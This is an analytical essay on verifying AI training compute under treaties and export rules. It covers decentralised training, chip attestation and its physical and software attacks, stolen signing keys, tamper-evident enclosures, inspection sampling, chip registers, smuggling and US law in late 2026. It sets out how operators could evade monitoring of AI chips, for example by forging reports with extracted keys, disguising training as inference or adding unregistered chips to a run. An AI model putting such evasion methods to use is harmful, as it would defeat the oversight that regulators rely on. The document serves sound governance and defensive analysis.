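With methods such as Branch-Train-Merge, developers train parts of a model separately and combine them later. Suppose a developer trains a shared starting model with 10^24 FLOP, then sends it to 90 sites, each of which uses another 10^23 FLOP to train an expert on one subject. Every expert's certificate shows 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding up the 90 certificates gives 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly ten times the true total, because it counts the shared model's training 90 times. With the full logs, the verifier can count that training once and get 10^25 FLOP.

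Before the merger, no single model has that total. Each expert is far below the European threshold, so a limit that chips enforce during training would not stop any of them, and the developer may not yet have decided which ones to combine. The merger may need no AI chip, since an ordinary computer can copy the experts into one file or average their weights. If the developer then discards the logs, the verifier's next opportunity comes when someone loads the combined model onto a covered chip, which would receive a large set of weights with no record of where they came from.

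## Can attestation be trusted when the chip's owner may cheat?

Data logs, licences and connection limits are only as reliable as the attestation reports behind them. Chipmakers designed these reports for customers who rent a machine and don't fully trust its host. Such a host usually has a business to protect, and cameras and locked cages can deter a rogue employee. When a regulator relies on the same reports, the party being checked owns the machine and can open it in private, work on it for years and buy more chips of the same model to practise on. Gloria Z adds that a state might also have influence over the chipmaker.

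Physical protection is harder still when the chips are spread across many sites. A verifier can put cameras and guards in a large data centre, but for a run spread over 100 offices it would need them in all 100, and in every other office that might be taking part.

### What do chipmakers promise?

Researchers with physical access have extracted secrets from current TEEs and defeated the protections of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The chipmakers had never promised to withstand such attacks. AMD announced no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel still considers them out of scope too, according to its *TEE.fail* (2025). Elsewhere, Intel acknowledges that an attacker with physical access can reach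 the attestation keys of SGX, its older protection for individual programs.

Companies sometimes fix such flaws anyway. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another flaw that requires physical access and falls outside the promised protection, but AMD released fixes for it in December 2025 as an extra precaution.

NVIDIA's white paper on confidential computing for the H100 likewise has a section on threats that are out of scope. In a 2024 RAND report that Ansari quotes, Kulp and colleagues state more directly that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

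Schneier on Security objects that physical access is what these protections are supposed to guard against. A cloud customer may still accept the exclusion of physical attacks, since most hosts have little reason to attack their own machines, but a verifier can't, because it wants to check the chip's owner.

Some attacks need only software. Gloria Z lists several that made protected memory readable or leaked keys. Chipmakers can patch many of the flaws these attacks exploit, but removing some of the features involved would slow the chips.

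### What can one stolen key do?

A verifier accepts a report if it was signed with a genuine chip's key. Gloria Z points out that anyone who has the key can sign a valid report about any software, even without the chip. The report would contain the right nonce and the expected hashes, so nothing in it would reveal that the key was stolen. Whoever stole the key can therefore keep signing false reports until someone discovers the theft in another way and the manufacturer revokes the key.

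The damage from an extracted key depends on how the verifier uses the keys. If the verifier accepts any valid report as evidence about a site, an evader can use one key to sign reports for any number of machines. If it keeps a register of chips and requires a separate report from each, the evader needs the key of every chip whose work it wants to hide. For the run with 800 H100s, that means 800 successful attacks instead of one. Because each chip's key is unique, it is also suspicious if the same identity is used in two places at once.

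This defence fails if someone misuses the manufacturer's own keys, which certify the keys of individual chips. Whoever controls them could certify a false key for any chip on the register without opening the chip. A government might pressure a chipmaker to do this secretly. Gloria Z therefore thinks states are unlikely to rely only on chipmakers based in one country, and suggests involving keys from several parties. If a chip needed two signatures, one from the manufacturer's key and one from a key the verifier had installed, the manufacturer alone could not forge a report.

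Revocation also has drawbacks. The original secret is in the chip's fuses, so nobody can replace it. If the secret leaks, the chip can never again give trustworthy reports, and its owner can no longer use the chip under a rule that requires attestation. Earlier reports also become doubtful, because the verifier may not know when the secret was stolen. If an attack works on a whole generation of chips, the verifier must either revoke the keys of many honest owners or accept reports that may be false. Ansari mentions a similar problem with the cryptography itself. If a method built into the hardware becomes insecure, the only remedy is to replace the hardware.

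### Sealing the hardware

Chips need better physical protection before a verifier can trust their keys. Petrie and Aarne propose sealing the AI chip and its guarantee processor in an enclosure, and describe two main kinds.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows whether someone has opened it. Developers could adapt the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material. Such an enclosure probably doesn't need a battery or self-destruct mechanism, so it should be quicker to develop than one that does. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

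A tamper-responding enclosure detects a break-in as it happens, then erases the device's keys or permanently disables the chip, perhaps by sending too high a voltage through it. For example, the enclosure's walls may contain a conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when someone cuts it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the machine is unplugged.

The protection a verifier needs depends on whether the cheat wants to stay hidden. A covert cheat, such as a company that pretends to comply, breaks the rules only if it expects to get away with it, so the risk of leaving evidence of tampering can deter it. A state that openly abandons a treaty doesn't care about broken seals, and only a device that disables the chip would stop it. Tamper evidence may therefore be enough when attestation is used to check what chips have done, but licences meant to restrict what chips can do in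 future need a device that disables the chip.

A third option is a physically unclonable function, which calculates a key from tiny physical irregularities that nobody can copy. If the irregularities are in the wall of the enclosure, breaking the wall destroys the key, even without a battery. But calculating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks without additional sensors. Another advantage, according to Gloria Z, is that this method could give chips an identity without a manufacturer having to generate and install a secret key.

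Any enclosure makes the machine harder to run:

- **Cooling.** An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. A barrier directly on the chip has to be very thin and conduct heat well, while a larger one has to let air or liquid through without letting tools in.
- **Repairs.** Even a group of 16 chips will usually have at least one hardware failure a year. If a technician had to open the enclosure each time, the verifier would have to supervise the work and reseal it. Otherwise the owner needs spare chips inside.
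- **False alarms.** By Scher and colleagues' prices, an enclosure with eight H100s holds about $250,000 worth of chips. A faulty sensor could destroy them all.

Larger enclosures are easier to design and could surround a whole data centre, but an attacker who breaches one gets access to everything inside. At small sites, every server would need its own enclosure.

Secure enclosures have protected cryptographic devices for decades. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, four devices on sale were certified to the highest level of FIPS 140, a standard that covers physical security. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older device from one of the makers. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they can't estimate how much this would cost per device. None of these enclosures has to remove as much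 heat as an AI chip produces.

### Inspections and independent sensors

Seals and meshes are useful only if someone notices when they break. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip should regularly send a signal that all is well, and that inspectors should investigate any chip that stops sending it. But someone with the chip's key could forge the signal, so inspectors also have to examine chips that appear fine.

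Suppose the register lists a million chips and an evader has tampered with all 800 in its run, which is 0.08% of the total. For a 95% chance of picking at least one of them, inspectors have to examine about 3,700 chips at random:

1 − 0.9992^3,700 ≈ 0.95

If the evader needs only one tampered chip at each of its 100 sites to pass data between groups that aren't allowed to connect, inspectors have to examine about 30,000 chips. Shavit's figures imply that one inspector can check about 1,000 chips a year, so this would take about 30 inspectors. That rate is probably too optimistic for small sites, because inspectors would spend much of their time travelling. The calculation also assumes that an inspector who examines a tampered chip always notices the tampering.

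The verifier can add its own sensors, such as the current probe that Gargiulo and Kulp clamped around a chip's power cables. Stealing a signing key doesn't change how much power the chip draws, so if an attested report describes an idle chip while the probe shows heavy use, the verifier knows something is wrong. Gloria Z argues that an operator would have to keep its false story consistent across all such signals, including random tests of what the chip holds in memory.

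Independent sensors help less when the operator's false report is close to the truth. An operator could report heavy inference while the chip trains, and the sensor would have to distinguish the two even if the operator disguised the training. The operator can also tamper with a sensor in its own building, so the sensor needs a seal and occasional inspections. Each extra layer makes successful cheating less likely but adds equipment that someone has to install and protect at every site.

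### How strong does the protection have to be?

Ansari argues that the answer depends on who might cheat, and distinguishes three tiers of adversary:

| Adversary | Likely methods | What protection should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding licence costs or reports | Altered firmware, disguised work, flaws in licence checks | Make cheating more expensive than complying |
| Well-funded non-state groups in permissive countries | The same, plus physical attacks on selected chips | Make cheating more expensive than complying |
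| States | Laboratory attacks on individual chips, back doors added during design or manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

Existing techniques such as signed firmware and secure boot can in principle stop most companies from cheating. Some proposals already struggle with the second tier. One design would scatter thousands of tiny security circuits, each with about 40,000 transistors, across a chip. Ansari doubts that this leaves enough room for defences against physical attack, and thinks a single well-protected enclosure is easier to defend.

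For states, Ansari takes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as the model rather than requiring chips to be absolutely tamper-proof. The IAEA combines records of declared nuclear material with inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. A state may be able to defeat the protection on its own chips, but it risks inspectors finding traces of the attack or contradictions in the chip register. Ansari also doesn't expect physical attacks to scale, because opening and altering thousands of chips one by one would be too expensive even for a state.

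The argument about cost is weaker for decentralised training near the European threshold, which takes about 800 H100s for a year. If tampering with a chip costs as much as the chip itself, about $31,000, tampering with all of them would cost another $25 million, doubling the cost of the chips. Many states could afford that. At this scale, deterrence has to come mainly from the risk of discovery, which supports Ansari's preference for tamper evidence but makes the inspections indispensable.

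Timing also matters more than it does for nuclear material. Gloria Z considers AI harder to verify, partly because a model is only a collection of numbers that anyone can copy and carry across a border. If inspectors find broken seals after the run, they can prove a violation but probably can't recover every copy of the model. They would have to visit often enough to have a good chance of finding the tampering during the run.

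Inspecting seals also does nothing against a back door built into the chip. Ansari regards this as the more serious threat from states, since one hidden change during design or manufacture could affect an entire production run. A state that controls the factory could then cheat without opening the chips' enclosures.

### Why might a state refuse the hardware?

The operator has reason to distrust the monitoring hardware too. A rival that helps to design it could add a way to spy on the chips or sabotage them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a signal or timer could stop the chips at a critical moment, or a hidden function could introduce small errors that slow research without an obvious cause. They compare the hidden function to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

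The fear of remote shut-off doesn't depend on a hidden back door, because some proposals openly let an authority disable chips by refusing to renew their licences. Ansari writes that this would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, power over infrastructure that other countries depend on. The IAEA has no comparable power, since it works with the consent of its members and can't switch off a reactor remotely. A tamper-responding enclosure could raise the same fear, because a mechanism that destroys a chip after a break-in might also do so on a secret command. This makes tamper-evident enclosures easier to accept.

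A state or company also has to consider what the device could reveal. A guarantee processor on the path of all incoming and outgoing data may see model weights, training data and customers' prompts. A verifier may tolerate a few compromised devices among thousands, because a large run needs many chips, but Petrie and Aarne note that one compromised device may be enough for the operator to lose a valuable model. Less intrusive measurements also carry risks. According to Gloria Z, researchers have used processors' performance counters, which record how the hardware is working, to infer secrets from protected programs.

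Private users also object that chip monitoring collects information about who uses the chips and how. Ansari cites warnings that corrupt or oppressive governments could misuse chip registers. Rules for large clusters affect a limited number of companies, but to find small training nodes, a government would also have to monitor universities, small firms and perhaps private homes, almost none of which would be training a dangerous model.

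Gloria Z replies that privacy and verification need not conflict, since an auditor can check a service's software without seeing any prompts. Citizens could use the same method to check that their government isn't misusing AI for surveillance. This argument is convincing for a fixed inference service but less so for research, where the code changes constantly. A register of chips would also show who owns them and where they are, even if nobody saw a prompt. Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible, so any scheme has to give up some privacy or some verification.

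### Open designs and mutual inspection

Publishing the design of the monitoring device could reassure both sides. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already develop open designs for the security components of chips, and some are used in commercial products, including Google's Chromebooks. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be open in this way. The AI chip's design could remain secret, because a device that controls all the chip's connections doesn't have to rely on what happens inside the chip. Rivals could then examine a fairly small component instead of asking NVIDIA to publish the design of its main product.

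An open design lets experts search for deliberate flaws, but it doesn't prove that the factory built what the design shows. Gloria Z acknowledges that manufacturing and supply chains are still quite opaque. A participating state might also add a weakness so subtle that reviewers miss it. Petrie and Aarne think such weaknesses may be very hard to rule out, especially in complex parts.

Mutual inspection can help check that finished devices match the published design. Each side could pick devices at random and take them apart in its own laboratory. Any sample would contain a back door that was built into every device, but the laboratory might not recognise it. If someone altered only a few devices, the change may be easier to recognise, but inspectors would need many samples to find one. Destroying samples is affordable for a small add-on device, but much less so for an AI chip that costs $31,000.

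Governments could also share control over the device. Petrie and Aarne would have the device accept new rules only if a set of previously agreed parties approved them. Some proposals would require most or all participating governments to approve certain large training runs. Shared control prevents one government from openly changing the rules or blocking a rival, but it doesn't remove a hidden back door. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such a system in detail, including what happens when one of the parties doesn't respond.

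### Doing without mutually trusted chips

Cankaya and colleagues' network tap avoids the problem because rivals don't have to trust the same processor. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple ones, such as the optical splitter, which contain no software and are much easier to inspect than a chip.

The same principle can apply to the facility that repeats selected computations. Each side brings its own machines to run the same calculation, and the facility releases only a short result in an agreed format. If one side's machines give a false answer, the two results differ. The sides then need a procedure to decide whether the cause was cheating or a fault, because an honest error could otherwise wreck an agreement. The operator must also ensure that the verifier's machines can't leak the data they process.

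This is the most promising of the three replies for a large data centre that both sides know about. A stolen attestation key would be useless, because the evidence doesn't depend on the AI chip's signature. But the verifier has to know where the chips are, and someone has to prevent the operator from routing data around the tap. At a site with eight chips, the taps and guards could easily cost more than the hardware they monitor. A verifier would most like to rely on the chips' own signatures at scattered sites, but it is also hardest to stop the owner from tampering with the chips at those sites.

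## What can be done about chips that do not attest?

Signed reports, guarantee processors and network taps provide no evidence about chips that lack the equipment or that the verifier doesn't know about. An operator who can't safely tamper with a monitored chip can use an unmonitored one instead.

### Which chips would a scheme miss?

Many chips, such as NVIDIA's A100, are too old to attest. Rahman finds that the A100 is often an evader's best choice anyway, because it is cheap, plentiful and has a lot of memory for its speed. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take a year on about 800 H100s or 2,500 A100s. At Rahman's prices, the A100s would cost about $18 million ($7,000 each) and the H100s $20 million ($25,000 each), so the evader would pay no extra for chips that can't attest.

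Other chips come from makers that may never join an attestation scheme. A node of 26 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, at $26,000 each, is about as fast as 16 H100s and has more than twice the memory, but costs about 70% more. A state with its own chipmaker could accept the extra cost and keep its chips out of a foreign scheme.

Whether the rules cover consumer graphics cards depends on how a regulator defines an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart expect an agreement to define certain products as "AI chips" and leave out the rest, as American export controls do. Consumer cards are poorly suited to training large models. They typically have 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory, so the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model alone would fill five or six of them. But they are numerous, and the volunteers' machines behind Folding@home had enough combined computing power for a run above the European threshold. A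 developer training in secret couldn't recruit volunteers publicly, and so would have to buy the cards.

A run can also mix covered and uncovered chips, since Decoupled DiLoCo works with hardware of different speeds. Rahman warns that an evader could use this to top up a declared run. Suppose a company accurately reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP on attested chips. Adding 100 unregistered H100s for a year would take the total just over 10^25 FLOP. Ordinary attestation reports would show nothing unusual, but Petrie and Aarne's data log would show that the attested chips had received data with no recorded history.

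The number of chips already outside official view is probably well above 800. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a news report, cites Senator Mike Rounds's office as saying that there are at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions of more than $100 million. An H100 and its share of the server cost about $41,000 by Rahman's figures, so $100 million from one network would buy about 2,400 chips, three times as many as the run needs.

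A worldwide scheme would need almost complete coverage to rule out such a run. Shavit based the inspection figures on 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, or 30 million H100-equivalents. Leaving 1% of that capacity uncovered would allow 375 runs a year of 10^25 FLOP each. To leave fewer than the 800 H100-equivalents needed for one such run a year, the scheme would have to cover more than 99.997% of capacity. Nobody could expect a register to achieve that, so the realistic aim is to make uncovered chips hard to collect and use in secret.

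### How long would new hardware take?

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues (2024) that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure metering on their chips, and that wide deployment would take another 4 years. If chipmakers began at the start of 2027, secure metering would be widely deployed sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

Petrie and Aarne later estimated a similar 3.7 to 7.9 years for replacing older chips in frontier training. The older chips would still work after that, and their owners might sell them cheaply. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the device in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. That would be much faster than replacing the chips, but a verifier can attach a device only to a chip it has found.

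Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms by readiness in April 2026. The ratings most relevant to decentralised training are:

| Rating | Measures |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud providers' records, customs data on chip sales, on-site inspections, coarse power monitoring |
| Near-term: needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registers, location checks in software, identity checks on cloud customers |
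| Needs research and development: plausible, but no working prototype | Workload attestation, FLOP meters on chips, guarantee processors, proofs of training, licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | Chips with built-in networking limits, training runs that start only when several governments approve them cryptographically |

Some of the reasons behind these ratings are out of date. Ansari writes that NVIDIA's confidential computing doesn't yet support several chips at once, but it now covers eight in one virtual machine. Ansari also writes that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against disguised training, but Rahman and Tajdari have since done so, as have Gargiulo and Kulp. The rating for workload attestation still seems right, because the chips' reports don't describe the work the chips do.

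Ansari also argues that a new chip feature needs to be ready before production spreads to more countries. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated production, so a few governments could require the feature in nearly all new chips. If production spreads first, more chips will come from makers outside the scheme.

### How better algorithms shrink the number that matters

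Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. Rahman uses an estimate that the efficiency of pre-training has tripled each year. For the strict treaty that MIRI proposes, the simulator assumes slower progress of 50% a year. If a given model takes 800 H100s for a year today, the number needed falls like this:

| Years from now | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows 50% a year |
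|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 800 |
| 2 | 89 | 356 |
| 4 | 10 | 158 |
| 5.5 | 2 | 86 |
| 8 | fewer than 1 | 31 |

The last two rows match the shortest and longest timetables of Aarne and colleagues. The middle column is hard to believe that far ahead, because it assumes that an exceptional rate of progress never slows. But the right-hand column also shows a problem with waiting for old chips to wear out. Even if owners scrapped half of the uncovered chips every two years, the remaining chips could train more such models than before, because the number needed for each model would fall by more than half in the same period.

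A threshold in FLOP doesn't change when algorithms improve. A run that needs only 3 × 10^24 FLOP to match an older model trained with 10^25 can legally go unreported, even if every chip attests perfectly. The regulator would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models of that quality, which would require many more small developers to report.

How much chips that do not attest matter depends on whether the rules aim to stop a fixed dangerous capability from spreading, such as help with making weapons, or to supervise the most advanced models. The number of chips needed to train a model with a fixed capability falls every year, while the number needed for the most advanced models has so far risen. Training GPT-5 would take about 5,300 H100s running for a year, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its training computation and before any losses from decentralisation.

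### Measures that don't need attestation

Rahman recommends four measures that could restrict hidden training without evidence of what each chip computes, and rates them as follows:

| Measure | Against private evaders | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes | Medium | Medium | Low |
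| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and none of the measures rates better than medium against a state.

**Registers and location checks.** A chip register would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap a chip. Rahman considers this especially effective against decentralised training, which costs about three times as much as centralised training at 10^25 FLOP over 100-megabit connections. An evader therefore has to buy more hardware and keep more chips off the register. MIRI's proposed treaty would begin by having its parties find and track a very large share of existing chips, which would leave few for an evader to collect.

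Location checks are cheap but imprecise. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, for an accuracy of about 20 miles at best. A circle with that radius covers some 1,250 square miles, about twice the area of Greater London. This accuracy is usually enough to show that a chip has left the country, which is the purpose of the check under export controls, but not to identify a particular office. Rahman's claim that authorities could track down the nodes therefore depends on the register also holding correct addresses.

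**Whistleblowers.** A decentralised run needs people to buy, install and repair machines at many sites, and any of them might report it. Rewards for reporting also work immediately, without new hardware. Rahman bases the idea on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties and has recovered billions of dollars.

The argument is strong for very large runs but weaker near the European threshold. Rahman's cheapest run of 10^25 FLOP uses 34 nodes with 16 chips each. At one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, those 544 chips would have about two failures a week, which a handful of trusted technicians could repair. The run of 10^26 FLOP uses 4,706 nodes and would have about 36 failures a day. A developer could hardly keep the technicians needed for that many repairs silent for two years. A state might manage it, because a foreign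 reward programme can't easily reach or protect its employees.

**A memory threshold.** The treaty's 16-H100 rule originally counted only computing speed. An evader could therefore put 50 A100s in one node, with about the same speed as 16 H100s but 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280. The extra memory allows a larger model on each node, which avoids much of the waste in decentralised training. Rahman proposes requiring registration above 1,280 gigabytes as well. This would reduce the largest model that fits on an unregistered node from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The evader would need about five times as many nodes for a model of equal quality, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more. (MIRI's earlier post said that the cost would nearly double.)

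These figures assume connections of 100 megabits per second. With 1 gigabit per second, 16 nodes of 16 H100s, which stay within both limits, reach 10^25 FLOP in Rahman's own simulator for $12.9 million instead of $31 million. The resulting model would be only slightly worse. Such connections are achievable, since many participants in Orion-100B had nearly that speed. The memory threshold closes an obvious loophole, but it adds nothing to the cost of this arrangement.

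In a challenge inspection, inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. Rahman cites a precedent in nuclear arms control, where the United States and Russia carried out 18 inspections a year between 2011 and 2022. Records or staff found at one node could expose the rest of the network. But 18 visits a year are useful only if inspectors have a lead, such as a tip or a chip missing from its registered address.

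Inspectors could also use purchase records to find a site. Rahman estimates that a hidden run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need about $441 million of hardware, which a private company in a market economy could hardly buy unnoticed. But 34 shell companies could buy the hardware for the $31 million run by spending about $900,000 each. Rahman suggests that auditors could look for split chip purchases, much as banks already look for customers who split payments to stay below reporting limits. Auditors would have less success with a state that buys from its own chipmaker.

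### Why registered chips still need workload checks

A register shows who has the chips but not what they compute. Even if the register is complete and every chip is at its registered address, a developer could train a model on 34 registered nodes and tell inspectors that each one serves customers or runs scientific simulations.

Scher and Thiergart divide verification into three steps. The verifier locates the chips, rules out sites that are too small for a large training run, and checks what the remaining sites are doing. Decentralised training undermines the second step, because several sites of about 5,000 chips could do a large run together. They conclude that verifiers may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. Rahman's results extend the problem to sites with 16 chips.

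Inspectors can sometimes check a workload without attestation from the chip. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. An inspector who is allowed to see the code could compare it with what the machine is doing, and could record the machine's power draw as a reference for later checks. This might work for a few dozen suspected sites, but inspectors couldn't do it continuously at every small site on the register, where workload attestation would be most useful.

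Attestation in turn depends on the register, because a verifier can notice a missing report only if it knows the chip exists. Registers are also closer to being ready, so governments would have reason to build them first even if they intended to require workload attestation later.

Baker and colleagues recommend six independent layers of verification for international agreements. One layer includes rewards for whistleblowers, and the sixth is conventional intelligence, including financial records. Workload attestation and network taps both fail on a chip that nobody has registered. Informants and intelligence services can find such a chip, but they can't measure how much training it has done. A verifier would need both kinds of evidence for a training run that mixes registered and hidden chips.

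### What does the law require in December 2026?

The United States is close to requiring a way to track the location or check the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad, so that they don't end up in countries such as China. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department impose this requirement. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century.

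The requirement is looser than "chip tracking" suggests. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would accept site inspections, location signals or company attestations. A company attestation here is a statement by the company, not a report signed by a chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them.

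*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who claims no legal expertise, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. It lists "periodic" audits as one option, and Rehman objects that an owner who can predict a visit can move the evidence beforehand. The bill covers chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it seems to leave out chips that are already abroad and stay with their owner, and all chips that remain in the United States.

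The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report illegal chip exports. The Senate has passed it, but it still appears to be awaiting a House vote. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, informants could receive 10–30% of the fines collected, and the authorities would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill would also protect informants from dismissal and harassment. It doesn't cover secret training, so an employee who reported a hidden run on legally purchased chips would get no reward. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs.

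A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 comes closer to regulating how chips are used. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, explains that data centres outside the United States may need a licence to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in countries including China. This can apply to chips already on site. But the rule depends on who the customer is, and a company that splits its work among small accounts under other names may not be recognised as one customer.

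On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its monitoring tool, now called Fleet Intelligence. The company had first presented the tool as an optional service that would help data centres keep their chips running well. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and that NVIDIA will also inspect some sites after delivery. NVIDIA has not announced a start date or penalties.

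According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Fleet Intelligence uses a program on each server to send telemetry to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. It works with three generations of chips but provides cryptographic attestation only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. NVIDIA describes that attestation as a check on the chips' integrity, which doesn't extend to the work they do.

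Even so, the telemetry could be useful for workload checks, because it includes power use and temperature, two of the nine signals that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training. NVIDIA might therefore be able to run a similar classifier on chips at many cloud companies without installing anything new, although it hasn't announced plans to do so. As with other telemetry, this would work better against a cloud company's customers than against the company itself.

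None of these American measures requires evidence of what a chip computes, and the European and Californian rules still rely on developers' own figures. As of December 2026, no law or international agreement in force appears to require workload attestation. The Chip Security Act might prompt American officials to consider it. The committee's version directs the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against chip misuse, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.
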